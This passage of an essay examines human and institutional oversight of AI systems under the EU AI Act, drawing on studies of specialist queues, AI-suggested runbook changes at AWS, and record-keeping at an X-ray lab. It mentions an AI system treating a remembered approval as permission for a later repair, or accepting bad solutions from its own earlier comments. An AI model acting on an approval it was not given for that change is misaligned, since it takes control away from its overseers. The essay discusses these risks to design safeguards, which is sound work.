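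Green proposes moving from human oversight to institutional oversight. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, an institution would have to justify and evaluate a system, and the plan would need democratic review and approval. Some practitioners share his worry about human oversight. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes one who complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

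Much of the experimental evidence supports Green, including the trained students who opened every reading they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

The best reply is that these abilities aren't fixed, and that lawmakers can require organisations to develop them. For example, students in the same simulation did better if they had seen the program fail early on. Under Article 14, a system that nobody can oversee effectively doesn't comply, however many people the hospital assigns to watch it. On this reading, the rule obliges the provider and the employer to create conditions in which people can catch errors, rather than assuming that they already can.

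Institutional review also can't replace the operator. A committee that approves a diagnostic system can't know that a technician will read his clamp meter too early months later. Only someone at the pump can catch that mistake. The technician is also better placed to check a suggestion than many of the officials Green had in mind, because he can measure the current again. A judge who receives a prediction about a defendant has nothing comparable to measure.

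The reply doesn't answer Green's point about proof. Article 14 doesn't specify what share of wrong suggestions overseers must catch, and the FDA mentions usability testing only as something developers may need in some cases. An organisation can therefore name an overseer without knowing how many errors that person catches. Before buying a system, a hospital could test its own staff on cases with known answers, including some with wrong suggestions. If they caught three errors in ten, the hospital could decide whether the system would still be safe if the other seven got through.

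### When to call a specialist

Operators have to call a specialist when a case is too hard for them, and several cases may need the same specialist at once. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (Zhou, Zhang and Peng, 2026) models this problem for automated work that passes through several stages.

In one example, an AI system prepares data, analyses it and writes a recommendation, saving its work after each stage. If an automatic test rejects the result, the error may lie in any of the three stages. Repeating only the last stage is quick but may preserve an earlier error, while starting again throws away good work. A specialist can locate the error, but other failed jobs may also be waiting for review.

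The model covers three linked decisions: whether to request a diagnosis for a failed job, which waiting request a free specialist should take, and how much work to redo once the specialist has reported. To see how they interact, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the error is in the last stage. Repeating that stage takes two hours, while redoing everything takes six and always works. The specialist needs one hour to find the error, and the repair then takes two hours if the error is in the last stage and three if it is earlier.

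| Plan | Average time until the job is done | Average specialist time |
|---|---|---|
| Redo everything | 6.0 hours | None |
| Repeat the last stage; if that fails, redo everything | 6.2 hours | None |
| Repeat the last stage; if that fails, call the specialist | 4.8 hours | 0.7 hours |
| Call the specialist at once | 3.7 hours | 1.0 hour |

Trying the last stage first is much better than redoing everything if a specialist will be free later, and slightly worse if not. The specialist's future availability therefore affects what to do before anyone has called him. Calling him at once finishes this job soonest but uses the most of his time, and a queue would add waiting time to both plans that involve him.

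Zhou and colleagues show that hiring more specialists can either raise or lower the total hours spent on diagnosis. Operators may ask for help on more jobs because the queue is shorter. But they may also risk a cheap repair first, knowing that help will be available if it fails, and then often not need the specialist. A manager who plans from last year's number of requests may misjudge how many specialists to hire, because that number depended on how hard it was to get a specialist.

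The practical gain in their test was small. They combined recorded repair results for 177 software defects with a simulated queue. Their method for coordinating the three decisions increased the share of jobs finished on time by 3.27 percentage points, compared with automated recovery alone. It raised the net value of the work by 1.85 per cent, but this gain was uncertain across the software collections the defects came from. In the model, a program decides when to call for help, so the test doesn't show whether busy technicians or nurses would ask at the right moment.

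### How a correction reaches the next case

A specialist's time is better used if the diagnosis also helps with the next similar fault, but for that it has to be added to the instructions that operators and the system use. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, describe an attempt to do this at Amazon Web Services. A team of eight engineers ran an online data service and kept runbooks, which are written instructions for diagnosing and fixing the service's known problems.

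A language model with access to the runbooks and the service's logs commented on each new incident, usually within a minute. It suggested a cause and some actions, and an engineer decided what to do. In the second phase of the study, when the engineer closed the incident, the model also compared its first comment with what the engineer had done and suggested a change to the runbook wherever it found a gap. The engineers decided which suggestions to adopt, and each change went through the team's usual review.

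Review is necessary because a mistake in a runbook carries over to later incidents. The program once proposed a step telling engineers to check a log file that didn't exist in that setting, and a reviewer rejected it. If he had accepted it, the program would have treated the step as an approved instruction during the next incident. D'Antonio and Xie similarly advise against letting the program read its own earlier comments directly, because those comments can lead it to accept bad solutions.

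The study covered 232 incidents over 17 weeks and had no control group. D'Antonio and Xie report that incidents took less and less time to resolve, and the engineers liked the system. Their weekly figures are less encouraging:

| | First phase (8 weeks) | Second phase (9 weeks), with suggested runbook changes |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 77 | 155 |
| Runbook changes | 28 | 21 |
| Changes per 100 incidents | 36 | 14 |
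| Average time to resolve an automatic alarm | 4.2 days | 4.7 days |

The paper reports 28 changes in the whole study, but its weekly counts add up to 49. By the weekly counts, the engineers made fewer runbook changes per incident after the program began suggesting them. They may have already filled the worst gaps, and one fault can set off several alarms. They were also busier, with about 17 incidents a week instead of 10. But workload doesn't explain every week. They made two changes in the week with the most alarms and none in one of the quietest weeks of the second phase. D'Antonio and Xie concluded that suggestions can't replace a policy that requires or rewards updating the runbooks.

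The program was also little help with new faults. In one incident caused by a faulty internal library, it found only a loosely related page. The engineer on duty solved the problem and wrote the new instructions himself.

### Four entries for one repair

Readers can draw the wrong lesson from a record that mixes up what people thought, what they did and what happened afterwards. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, recommend recording these separately. They draw on experience with language-model systems at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray laboratory near Chicago, but they haven't measured the effect of their advice on records.

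They recommend separate entries for the diagnosis, the proposed change, the authorized action and the verified recovery. For the pump whose relay was set too low, the entries might look like this:

| Entry | Example | What a later reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The relay is set to 8 amps, but the motor is rated at 12 | What the technician believed, and on what evidence |
| Proposed change | Set the relay to 12 amps | Whether the remedy suited the diagnosis |
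| Authorized action | The supervisor approves, and the technician turns the dial at 14:10 | Who allowed the change, and whether anyone made it |
| Verified recovery | The pump runs for an hour without tripping | Whether the change worked |

Suppose the log contains only "relay fault, fixed" and the pump trips again the next day. The next technician can't tell whether the diagnosis was wrong, the dial slipped back or nobody turned it. A system that learns from closed cases would count this one as a confirmed relay fault and might suggest the same diagnosis more readily next time. With four entries, the system could exclude cases in which nobody had tested the pump afterwards.

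The separation also prevents one kind of authority from being mistaken for another. Correctly diagnosing a fault doesn't give a system permission to repair it, and Du and colleagues insist that a system must not treat a remembered approval as permission for a later action. The approval should name the particular equipment and change, and the software should check the approval again before making the change. A command that runs without an error doesn't prove that the equipment recovered. Similarly, when an operator presses a stop button, the screen shouldn't report that the operation has stopped until the equipment confirms it.

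Du and colleagues would let both scientists and AI systems propose a reusable procedure from such records. The procedure would become official only after evaluation, expert review and approval. It would have a version number, and users could return to the previous version. Its record would list the scientist it came from, the evidence for it and the conditions in which it applies. The conditions matter because, for example, raising the setting to 12 amps is right for this motor but could burn out a smaller one.

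Several reports that repeat the same logbook entry count as one piece of evidence, like two displays that share a sensor. If somebody later corrects that entry, the software should flag for review every procedure that relied on it, including those outside the session where the correction was made.

When an entry is corrected, the old one should stay in the history, with the time of the correction. An investigator can then distinguish what the operator could have known at the time of the decision from what came to light later. Otherwise, a supervisor reviewing a mistaken override may punish the operator for trusting a meter reading that everyone now knows was false.

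Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep for at least six months any automatically generated logs they control, unless other laws provide otherwise. If a fault recurs after eight months, the log of the first repair may have been deleted, leaving the next technician with only what somebody wrote into the procedure.
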